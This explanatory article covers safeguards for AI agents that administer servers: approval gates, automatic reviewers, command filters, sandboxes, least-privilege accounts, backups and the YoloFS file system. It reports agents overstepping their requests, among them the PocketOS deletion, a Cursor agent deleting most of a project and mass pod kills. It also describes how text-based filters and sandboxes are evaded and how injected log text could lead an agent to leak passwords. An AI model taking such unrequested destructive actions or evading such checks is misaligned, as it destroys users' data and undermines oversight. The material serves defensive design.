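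In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, or at least two working days, but at a success rate that no administrator would accept. At an 80% success rate, the horizon falls to 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which is not a strong source.

METR doesn't publish figures for higher success rates, but the two points allow a rough calculation, assuming that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time task length doubles and that the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours.

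| Chance of success | Time a person would need | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | METR, as a minimum |
| 80% | 3 h 6 min | Blockchain.News |
| 95% | About 30 min | Calculated |
| 99% | About 4 min | Calculated |

On this curve, an agent would succeed at a ten-minute job, such as fixing the port conflict in the nginx example, about 98% of the time. If it did ten of these a day, it would fail roughly once every five days.

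The calculated rows are only an illustration. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It also calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or longer, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

The tasks are also mainly about software, machine learning and security, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work, and a request such as "The website is slow, please look into it" is messier than these tasks.

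An agent that succeeds 50% of the time on average can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. An administrator who records which jobs an agent has handled well can therefore predict its success better than by relying on the average.

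METR's figures also don't show how reliable people are. The time for each task comes mostly from people who finished it, so the horizon doesn't account for those who failed. People also fail more often at long jobs, and the volunteers in 2004 had a lot of trouble with tasks of one or two hours.

Dividing a long job into short stages makes it safer only if the server is checked after each one. On the curve above, a half-hour stage has a 95% chance of success, so six in a row would all succeed about 74% of the time, slightly less than the 80% for a single three-hour job. A check after each stage limits a failure to half an hour of lost work and keeps the next stage from building on it.

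## Does human approval of commands prevent damage?

Approval prevents damage when a person reads the request and can tell from it what the command will do, but often neither happens. In a large experiment by Anthropic, people who reviewed commands one at a time refused only about one in seven of the clearly dangerous ones. An automatic check caught far more of them, but such checks can miss dangers that only someone who knows the server would see.

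### What a person can add

An approval gate pauses the harness until a person allows or refuses a command. The main reason to have one is that the person may know things the agent can't find out, such as which of two identical databases customers are using.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that better models won't remove the need for a human, because the request lacks information the agent needs. In one of their examples, deleting all `.tmp` files is safe in most projects, but not in one where a program stores unfinished orders in them. They add that a second model can't simply replace the person, because text that tricks the agent may also trick the model checking it.

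Checking a command also takes little time compared with dealing with an irreversible loss. Reading one might take 15 seconds, whereas the founder of PocketOS spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings after the deletion there. But nobody knows in advance which command will be destructive, so a person has to check them all. If an agent runs 200 commands in a session, that takes 50 minutes and removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

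Wang and colleagues also cite company practice. In April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined asked for approval while the agent was working, and none let a model alone decide whether an action was safe. This argument has since weakened. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since August new sessions on most of the company's subscription plans have used an automatic reviewer instead of a person. The argument from missing information still holds, because an automatic reviewer also lacks information that nobody wrote down.

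### When the harness asks

Harnesses differ in when they involve a person:

| What the person approves | When the harness asks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each command | Before most commands that could change something | Dozens or hundreds of requests |
| A whole plan | Once, before the work starts | The agent may later do something the plan doesn't mention |
| Leaving the sandbox | When a command needs files or network access outside a restricted area | No question about damage inside that area |
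| Doubtful commands | When the agent or a checking program is unsure | The person never sees a danger that the program missed |

Reviewing a plan lets a person object to the whole approach, which is hard to judge from single commands. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, recommends approving a plan only if it names every file or system that will change, the effects outside the machine and a way to undo the work. When approving a plan in Claude Code, the person also chooses how much they will see afterwards. One option is to go back to approving each edit, and another is to leave the rest of the session to the automatic reviewer. Even someone who has read the plan carefully can easily overlook that choice.

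Codex and Cursor normally run commands in a sandbox and ask the user for approval only when a command fails there. This avoids many requests, but those that remain come when work has just stopped and approving is the quickest way to continue. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests of this kind push users to turn the sandbox off completely.

An agent that asks for approval only when it is unsure won't ask when it is confident but wrong. The PocketOS agent, for example, guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment, and it didn't ask. For this reason, some newer systems use a separate program to pick out the doubtful commands for human approval.

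No form of approval works when nobody is there to give it. Claude Code's non-interactive mode, which suits scheduled jobs, blocks any command that needs approval if the session starts in Manual mode. This is safe, but it also prevents any unattended repair that needs a command nobody allowed in advance.

Asking a person to approve each action seems to work better than having them write all the rules in advance, but it still lets a lot of overreach through. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that the participants had written themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or letting a model review the actions. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person explicitly approved them.

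### What the request leaves out

Approval requests usually show the command, not its effect. One of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected concerns a request to run `python3 setup.py`. Python developers have long used that file name for installation scripts, so the request looks routine. In this invented example, the script does install the required packages, but it deletes the shop's uploaded files first:

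```
$ cat setup.py
import shutil, subprocess
shutil.rmtree("/srv/shop/uploads")
subprocess.run(["pip", "install", "-r", "requirements.txt"])
```

`python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in `setup.py`, but the person approving it sees only the command. The command doesn't show that running the script deletes `/srv/shop/uploads`. To find that out, the person has to read the script and any other file it loads. An earlier approval of the same command may not cover the current script, because the agent may have rewritten it since then. `make install` and `bash deploy.sh` have the same problem.

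A longer command can be just as hard to judge. In a test by Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a shell script in which only a few characters, a `sed -i` command, changed the file. The rest of the script checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, and searched for the result afterwards.

The user could also choose to allow `sed -i` without further questions. This permission is broader than it sounds, because `sed -i` can change any file that the account can write to. An agent with root access could then change the system's user accounts or the web server's settings without asking for approval.

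In 80 of the study's 105 reports about approval, the user had let the agent run commands without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do. Six reports had both problems.

In most of these cases, no one was asked to approve the command, so the damage did not come from someone misjudging a request. Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative requests lead people to allow everything. That is plausible, but public reports rarely establish why someone changed a setting months earlier. The reports also omit the harmful commands that users refused.

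One case shows how turning off a protection for one task can lead to wider damage. A Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or use another tool, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

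People could approve 97% of commands even if they read every one. If one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. Comparing the approval rates for commands and plans is more informative, though people may also reject a plan only because they prefer a different design.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the requests tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without approval. Many of these rules allow every Python or Node.js command, which is almost as broad as allowing everything. About 62% of users had turned off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

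These permissions tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that only two of 21 systems offered any way to narrow an agent's permissions again. In Claude Code, a user can inspect the rules with `/permissions`. Project-level approvals stay in a settings file, so one granted during a hurried repair may still apply months later. An administrator should review these rules after any unusual job.

Anthropic also ran an experiment to see whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, an approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automatic reviewer.

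| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers refused fewer as they tired, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

The table also shows that the testers added little to auto mode. They caught six of the 116 commands it allowed. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of all the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

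This is strong evidence that people stop reading the commands they approve, but weaker evidence about how an administrator would behave on a live server. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no data of their own to lose. They also had no special knowledge of the machine, and that knowledge is the main reason to ask a person. The danger was visible in the text of the command. If the command had looked harmless but pointed to the wrong database, someone who knew the server might have done better than the automatic reviewer.

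Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it sells the automatic reviewer as part of its product. Its evidence from real sessions is less convincing than the experiment. Among sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. But users chose their own mode, and they may well choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which alone could explain the gap.

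### What practitioners say they check

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues asked 18 software practitioners who use agents at work how they decide, in interviews that mostly lasted 30 to 45 minutes. They then surveyed 115 practitioners to see whether the answers held more widely. Twelve of the 18 interviewees used Claude Code, and 13 worked for large companies. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and more than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil, so the sample doesn't represent administrators in general.

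The practitioners said their decisions depend on how risky an action is, how much it affects, whether it fits the task and where the agent is running. They were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk access but much more reluctant to allow destructive actions, administrator rights, access to sensitive data or anything outside the task. How closely they checked an action also depended on how much they trusted the agent and how much time they had.

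These rules are sensible, and under them the testers in Anthropic's experiment should have refused nearly every dangerous command. Part of the explanation may be that people describe what they intend to do. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of code review that found a gap between reviewers' stated intentions and their behaviour. Another part is that people can apply a rule against destructive actions only when they recognise an action as destructive. The practitioners said they understand an agent mainly through what they can see, such as its output and the changed files, and much less through what happens in the background, which is where the deletion happens with `python3 setup.py`.

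An administrator is most likely to approve an unfamiliar command under time pressure, when a website is down and customers are complaining, which is also when a mistake does the most damage.

The researchers conclude that a harness shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A user who has approved `systemctl restart nginx` ten times probably wants the agent to stop asking about it, but one who has approved ten different commands in a row may have stopped reading them.

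### Letting a program choose the doubtful commands

An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired. According to Anthropic, auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project, use tools that only read or search files, and take any action the user has specifically permitted. A second model reviews everything else, including other shell commands.

This model works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check, deliberately set to err toward flagging actions. If it flags an action, the model reasons about it before deciding whether to block it. When the model blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops and asks a person. In auto mode, a person therefore mostly sees cases in which the agent keeps trying after being blocked.

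The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. This keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and keeps instructions that an attacker has planted in a file from reaching it. But the reviewer also lacks most of what the agent has learned about the server. In the nginx example, it would see a request to fix nginx and a command that stops Apache, but not the output that showed Apache running as a regular service since September.

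In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

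Auto mode has also stopped some large mistakes. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

Ambiguous requests are harder for auto mode. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions in a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous server and deployment scenarios. Real work contains more clear requests, so 81% is not its normal miss rate. But many of the misses were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't check. If an administrator starts Claude Code in `/etc/nginx`, the web server's live configuration would presumably count as project files. Starting it in an empty directory is safer.

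A simpler approach is to judge only the text of the command. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that scores each command on its structure, the program it runs, the files it touches and its similarity to known attacks. For example, reading `/etc/os-release` gets a low score, while adding a line to `/etc/profile`, which the shell runs at login, gets a high one. The checker allows commands with low scores and blocks those with high scores. It also blocks mid-scoring commands if there is strong evidence against them, and sends the other mid-scoring commands to a model. In the main test, it sent only 23 of 549 commands to the model.

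CARE caught 167 of 220 dangerous commands (75.9%) and blocked 3 of 329 harmless ones (0.9%). On commands from other collections, it blocked between 8% and 13% of the harmless ones, so it would probably block more than 0.9% in a new environment. Changing system files also raises a command's score, even though administrators have good reasons to do it.

The dangerous commands came mainly from collections of attacks, such as ones that steal passwords or give an intruder lasting access, and they provide little evidence about accidents. CARE doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't detect when an agent is deleting the wrong database.

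### One destructive command in 200

Suppose an agent runs 200 commands on a server, and one of them would destroy data. This table applies the published error rates to that session:

| Check | Chance of flagging the destructive command | Harmless commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None, a person sees everything | 100% | 199 |
| CARE | 76% | 2 |
| CARE's rules without the model, normal setting | 76% | 4 |
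| CARE's rules without the model, more sensitive setting | 97% | 46 |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 93% | 17 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 1 |

The rates for CARE and auto mode were measured on different commands, so the table can't show which is better. In both, reducing one kind of error increased the other. When Liu and colleagues used CARE's rules without the model and made them more sensitive, the chance of missing the destructive command fell from 24% to 3%, but needless alarms rose from about 4 to 46. Auto mode's second stage removes 16 of the 17 needless alarms but lets through more of the dangerous commands.

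If the harness asks a person to approve a flagged command, the person has to refuse it to prevent the damage. The chance of preventing the damage is therefore the chance that the command is flagged multiplied by the chance that the person then refuses it.

If a person reviews all 200 commands and refuses dangerous ones as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, the chance that they stop the dangerous command is 13.6%. If auto mode has an 83% chance of flagging that command and then asks the same inattentive person, the chance falls to 11%, because auto mode misses some dangerous commands and the person is no more careful. But most people would probably look more closely if they got only one or two requests in the whole session. If they refused the flagged command half the time, the chance of stopping it would rise to 42%.

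CARE's more sensitive setting could protect less. It would almost certainly flag the destructive command, but the person would also get 46 other requests. If they had become as careless as the testers were after 50 requests, the chance of preventing the damage would be about 5%.

If auto mode blocked the command without asking anyone, it would stop it 83% of the time, but it would also block roughly one harmless command per session. For actions that nobody can undo, this is better than asking the administrator to click "yes". If the command was right, the administrator can still type it, which takes more thought than a click. Anthropic blocks sending a company's code or secrets to an outside service in this way, and users can add their own rules for what to block.

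Even then, about one destructive command in six would get through. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. Given how its testers performed, this review would only help if it differed from the usual stream of approval requests.

### What a useful request contains

Soldani lists questions to answer before approving a command, including which files, account or host it touches, whether it relies on a broad wildcard, whether the effect is reversible, and whether a read-only command could provide the same information. A good request would answer these without making the person investigate. Suppose an agent has to free some disk space and wants to run `rm -rf /srv/backup/old/*`. The name suggests that the files are old, but four read-only commands give a different picture:

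```
$ hostname
db1
$ readlink -f /srv/backup/old
/srv/backup/2026-10
$ du -sh /srv/backup/2026-10
212G    /srv/backup/2026-10
$ ls -t /srv/backup/2026-10 | head -n 1
shop-2026-10-31.sql.gz
```

The request could then look like this:

| What the person needs to know | Answer |
|---|---|
| Target | `/srv/backup/2026-10` on `db1`, the production database server |
| Effect | Deletes 212 GB of backups, the newest from 31 October |
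| Reversibility | None, unless another machine has a copy |
| Read-only alternative | Find out what else is filling the disk with `du -xh --max-depth=2 /` |

An administrator who reads this can see in a few seconds that the command would delete last month's backups, because `old` is a link to them.

The facts in an approval request should come from the machine, not from the agent's description. The PocketOS agent would have described its target as a staging volume, and an approver who trusted that description would have approved the command. Claude Code can explain a command before the user approves it, which helps with unfamiliar options, but the model's explanation can contain the same wrong assumption as its command. Someone also has to tell the agent that `db1` is the production server, or make that obvious in the server's name.

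The administrator may be unable to get these four answers for a script such as `setup.py` without reading its code. They can refuse approval until the agent shows them the script, or have the agent run it on a copy of the data first.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that harnesses distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an approach. If an administrator only clicks "no" on an `rm` command that would delete backups, the agent may reasonably conclude that the command was the problem and delete the same files with `find -delete`. Replying "Don't delete any backups, find the space somewhere else" forbids deleting them with any command.

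## Which technical limits reduce the need for approval?

The most dependable limits are ones the agent can't change, such as an account that can only read files, or a backup on a machine the agent can't log in to. They hold even when the model is wrong about what a command will do. Filters that look for dangerous words in a command are much weaker. A newer method lets the agent edit files but applies the changes only after a person accepts them. It works well for files, but not for changes to running programs or remote services.

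### Tools that only read

Fedora's linux-mcp-server, which Red Hat engineers started, gives an agent a fixed set of tools instead of a shell. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside programs. The agent can use the tools to list processes, check the state of a service, read log entries, and view network connections or disk usage, but not to delete files. According to Red Hat, the first release ran only commands that its developers had vetted.

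The server runs on the machine the agent is examining or reaches other machines over SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote Linux system. It logs in with a key instead of a password. *Security Best Practices*, in RHEL Lightspeed's documentation, warns that the alternative HTTP connection has no authentication, so anyone who can reach it could query the machine.

Read-only tools don't protect a server from bad advice. In one of Fedora Magazine's sample sessions, a small local model found 238 GB of container files and recommended `podman system prune -a`. According to its output, the command deletes only things that no running or stopped container uses, but the command also deletes stopped containers. In another session on a Fedora machine, the model recommended updates with `apt`, Debian's package tool. The agent couldn't run either command, but a person in a hurry could paste either one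 into a terminal.

Reading can also reveal secrets. The tool for log files opens only files that an administrator has listed, and none if the list is missing. But Stacklok's *redhat-linux*, an entry in a catalogue of such servers, also lists a general `read_file` tool. A website's settings file often contains its database password, and a process list can show a password typed as part of a command. Unless the model runs locally, whatever the agent reads goes to the model's provider. Anyone who visits a website can also put text in its access log. If that text tricks an agent that also has a web tool, the agent could send a password it has read to an attacker.

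### Scripts under guard

The same server can now run scripts as well, though only if the administrator turns on an experimental option. RHEL Lightspeed's *Guarded Command Execution* describes the procedure:

1. The agent submits a script with a description and says whether it only reads.
2. A second model, the gatekeeper, checks that the description is true, that the code is clear and safe, and that it follows a fixed policy. The policy allows new software only from sources already set up on the machine, and no other downloads.
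3. If the script passes, the server issues a token. The tools that run scripts require this token, so the agent can't skip the check.
4. If the script changes the system, a person has to approve it.
5. The server runs the script, in a sandbox where possible.

Red Hat demonstrates this on a machine where users couldn't create files in `/app1`, even though it had 9.7 GB free. The fixed disk tool showed nothing wrong. The agent then ran `df -i` and found that the file system had used all 12.6 million of its inodes, the records it needs for each file and directory. Another script found the directory responsible. The employee running the demonstration then asked the agent to raise the share of space for inodes from 30% to 35%. Only that command required approval, so the employee read one request instead of one for every step.

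These checks are weaker than a fixed set of read-only tools, because they rely on a model to determine whether a script is read-only. The documentation lists three gatekeeper models that the developers tested, but shows question marks instead of scores. It also calls the sandbox "rudimentary". Red Hat's *Using the MCP server for RHEL to enable AI assistants* describes the software as a developer preview that nobody should use in production.

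According to RHEL Lightspeed's *Script Execution*, the server runs every Bash script with `set -euo pipefail`, one protection that doesn't depend on a model. These options make Bash stop at most failed commands and at any use of an unset variable, and treat a pipeline as failed if any command in it fails. They would catch a failed installation in `./install.sh | tail`. They would also stop `rm -rf "$OLD"/*` if `OLD` were unset, but not if it were set to an empty value.

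### Accounts and tokens with fewer rights

An agent with a shell needs an account of its own. Red Hat CoP's *Design considerations*, a guide to running AI on Red Hat systems, recommends service accounts with as few rights as possible, and `sudo` to control which commands they can run. For example, this rule lets the account `agent` run exactly one command as root:

```
agent ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart nginx
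```

With this rule, the agent could restart nginx but couldn't stop or uninstall Apache. It could still take the website down by restarting nginx with a broken configuration, because nginx would stop and then fail to start. `systemctl reload nginx` is safer, because nginx keeps its old settings if the new ones are invalid.

The administrator also has to know everything an allowed program can do. An agent allowed to run `sudo find` to search the whole disk can also delete files, because `find` has a `-delete` option. Adding the agent's account to the `systemd-journal` group, as RHEL Lightspeed suggests, is a better way to let it read the system log than letting it run commands as root.

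Memory limits also help. If the agent's jobs run in a control group (a set of processes with a shared limit) and exceed its memory limit, the kernel is likely to kill one of those jobs rather than the database.

The same principle applies to services outside the machine. A token that works only in the test environment can't delete the live database, even if the agent targets it by mistake. The token in the PocketOS case had no such limit. If the agent only has to answer questions about a database, its database account needs permission only to read rows.

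A narrow token doesn't help if the agent can find a broader one. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, recommends that a harness hide the usual locations of login keys from every tool and remove variables with secret-sounding names from each command's environment. He reports that his own harness doesn't yet meet the rule about login keys. Files such as `.env` are harder to hide because they often contain passwords the project needs to run. Sandboxes also often cover the commands an agent runs but not the harness's built-in tool for reading files. The surest protection is to keep production credentials off any machine or account the agent uses.

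### Backups out of the agent's reach

Backups can keep damage from being permanent, though they don't prevent it. The losses that Zhong and colleagues classed as permanent included personal files without a backup and work not yet saved in Git.

Git is a weak backup on its own. It doesn't store files that the user has told it to ignore, which are often the large or sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary directory that the agent can delete. File systems such as Btrfs and ZFS can take snapshots of the whole disk, but an agent with root access can delete those too. Restoring such a snapshot also discards any data written since, such as customers' orders.

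Backups on a separate machine are still at risk if the server has a login for that machine, because an agent with root access on the server could use it to delete them. The server needs such a login if it sends files to the backup machine in a nightly job. It is safer to have the backup machine log in to the server and fetch the files, because the server then needs no login for the backup machine.

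The backup machine should keep copies from several days, because the latest may already contain an agent's mistakes. Someone also has to practise restoring them, as GitLab's missing backups showed. Even a good backup lacks changes made after it was taken, and the service may be down during the restore.

### Why filters on command text fail

Many harnesses compare each shell command with a list of patterns and allow it, block it or ask the user. Zhong and colleagues counted more than 100 built-in rules each in Codex and GitHub's Copilot. The basic problem is that many different commands can have the same effect. Each of these deletes `app.log`:

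```
$ rm app.log
$ unlink app.log
$ find . -name app.log -delete
$ python3 -c 'import os; os.remove("app.log")'
```

A filter that blocks `rm` doesn't block other commands that delete files. Rules for a harness's built-in tools have a similar gap, because an agent that can't open a file with the harness's reading tool can often print it with `cat`.

A single command can also have different effects depending on its arguments. A user who allows every `sort` command allows both `sort names.txt`, which prints a sorted list, and `sort names.txt -o /etc/hosts`, which overwrites a system file.

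Joshi explains that a better filter is hard to write because a harness can't use the same way of reading commands both to approve safe ones and to refuse dangerous ones. Approving a command without asking requires working out exactly what the shell will do with it, while refusing dangerous commands requires catching any that might be dangerous, even when their effects are uncertain.

The command `ls "$(./cleanup.sh)"` starts with `ls`, but Bash first runs the script `cleanup.sh` to find out what to list. Under a strict reading, a harness doesn't approve this command because part of it is unknown. In `$TOOL -rf /srv/old`, the variable `TOOL` may contain `rm`. A filter that looks for the exact word `rm` would miss this, so under a broad reading the harness treats the command as a possible deletion. A harness that used the broad reading for approvals would have to guess, and one that used the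 strict reading for refusals would miss disguised deletions.

Joshi recommends using both readings and asking the user about anything that neither settles. For approvals, he prefers a short list of forms known to be safe to a long list of dangerous ones, so that the user is asked about unfamiliar syntax instead of it being approved automatically. The drawback is more requests for unusual but harmless commands. Even `git status` needs care, because a repository's settings can make Git run another program.

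Joshi says his own harness doesn't fully meet this standard either. His paper is one developer's work, and most of its tests come from a single harness, but the argument about the two readings doesn't depend on those tests. A strict filter is still useful for approving simple read-only commands, but it can't be the main protection for the data.

### Sandboxes and why people turn them off

A sandbox removes the need to interpret commands, because the operating system enforces the limits whichever program the agent uses. If the agent can't write to `/srv/backup`, all four ways of deleting a file will fail there.

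A sandbox doesn't protect the files it lets the agent change. This is a bigger problem for server work than for programming, because a programmer's agent can do most of its work in one directory, while an administrator's agent may have to edit `/etc/nginx`, install packages and restart services. When a job requires these actions, the sandbox has to allow them, and then it no longer protects the things most likely to break.

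In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, sandboxes blocked test suites, software builds and access to graphics processors. Such failures cause repeated approval requests, which lead some users of Codex and Cursor to turn the sandbox off. Both harnesses use Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a running program add restrictions but not remove them, so loosening the limits means restarting the program with new rules and repeating the failed work. Of the six harnesses the researchers compared, only Codex and Cursor had a sandbox on by default.

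Turning off approval requests can also turn off the sandbox. Joshi tested ten other harnesses, and all those with a mode that allows everything ran without a sandbox in that mode. He didn't record the versions, so some may have changed since. An administrator who wants fewer requests should check that the sandbox stays on.

A sandbox can also have less obvious gaps. An LLM agent that can't read an SSH key may still be able to log in with it through the key agent, a program that keeps unlocked keys ready for use. The LLM agent may also write a script inside the sandbox that a scheduled job later runs outside it with full rights.

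### Holding changes back until someone accepts them

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits on top of the existing one, to let an agent work without constantly asking for approval while still protecting the user's files. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original unchanged. The agent sees the new version as if it had replaced the original.

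Suppose the agent runs the `setup.py` that deletes a shop's uploaded files before installing packages. Under YoloFS, the files disappear only from the agent's view. The user can list the changes before deciding, as in this shortened, invented example:

```
$ yolo review
Deleted: /srv/shop/uploads
$ yolo abort
```

`yolo abort` discards all the changes, and `yolo commit` makes them real. The agent can't run either of them on its own changes.

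The agent can check its own work as well. YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else. Stratus, the repair agent tested in SREGym, also undoes failed attempts, but YoloFS can undo any file change, including ones the agent didn't expect. It also keeps the abandoned versions, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

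Undoing a change doesn't help if the agent has read a secret, so YoloFS also controls access. For each path, the user can allow everything, allow only reading, require approval for writing, require approval for any access, or deny everything. When a program tries to open a file that requires approval, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path and the type of access. The user can answer once or set a rule for future requests, and can change the rules without restarting the agent. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

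A rule such as "never write to `/etc/passwd`" then applies to `sed`, Python and every other program, so it is much easier to judge than permission to run any `sed -i` command.

### How YoloFS did in tests

The researchers tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS, along with three other harnesses. In 11 tasks, an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a program meant to check code for mistakes also deleted source files. Another 112 tasks each required a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project.

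| Agent | Hidden damage occurred (of 11) | Asked the user first (of 11) | Routine tasks completed | Requests per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 0 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 10 | 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 9 | 0 | 75% | 2.2 |

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 tasks, although nobody had told it to look for damage. After running a command that was supposed to tidy the code, it found that two documents were gone, restored the previous snapshot and only then read the script. In the other three tasks, it treated the damage as part of the task. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to another directory and deleted the original. The real files were safe because the user had not yet decided whether to apply the changes.

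Codex asked the user for approval in all 11 tasks, but its requests showed only the command, not the hidden damage. A user would probably have approved many of them. Gemini CLI avoided damage in two tasks only because it failed to run the command.

On the routine tasks, YoloFS averaged 0.4 approval requests, less than half as many as Claude Code alone, with about the same success rate. Codex also averaged 0.4. The test program approved every request and chose "don't ask again" where it could, so the figures measure how often a user would be interrupted, but not whether the user would answer well.

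The test of hidden damage was fairly easy. Each project had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out. A software update on a server can change thousands of files, and one wrong deletion would be much harder to spot. YoloFS's developers also designed the tests and used models that are now old.

The three tasks in which Claude Code accepted the damage matter most to an administrator, because someone has to notice these mistakes in the final review. The researchers didn't test whether people do. Reviewing the real changes is more informative than reviewing a series of commands, but it is still a form of approval, and people tired of approving may accept the list without reading it. In one of the team's speed tests, the final step applied changes to more than 100,000 files. Nobody would read a list that long, so a harness would have to group the changes and put deletions and system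 files first.

### What YoloFS cannot reverse

YoloFS can reverse only changes to files, and only until the user accepts them. After that, the administrator needs a backup. If the agent reads a password and sends it somewhere, YoloFS can't undo the leak, and it doesn't prompt for approval before the agent reads a password in a file it's allowed to read. YoloFS also can't undo a request to a remote service, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's volume, or restore the work a process had in memory when the agent killed it.

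Databases are a less obvious gap in YoloFS's protection. An agent normally changes a database by sending a command to the database program, which then writes to its own files. That program runs outside YoloFS, so its changes take effect immediately. In the Prisma accident, YoloFS would probably have reported no deleted files even though all 22 tables lost their contents.

The same separation makes some repairs awkward. If an agent corrects nginx's configuration under YoloFS, the running nginx still uses the original file, so restarting it won't apply the fix until a person accepts the edit. Before then, the agent could test the new settings by starting a second copy of nginx on another port.

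For actions outside the file system, the service itself has to provide the protection. A database can cancel a group of changes if the agent made them in a transaction it hasn't yet committed. A hosting company can delay deleting a volume, as Railway now does for 48 hours. Killing a process has no such delay, so the agent's account should not be allowed to stop other users' processes.
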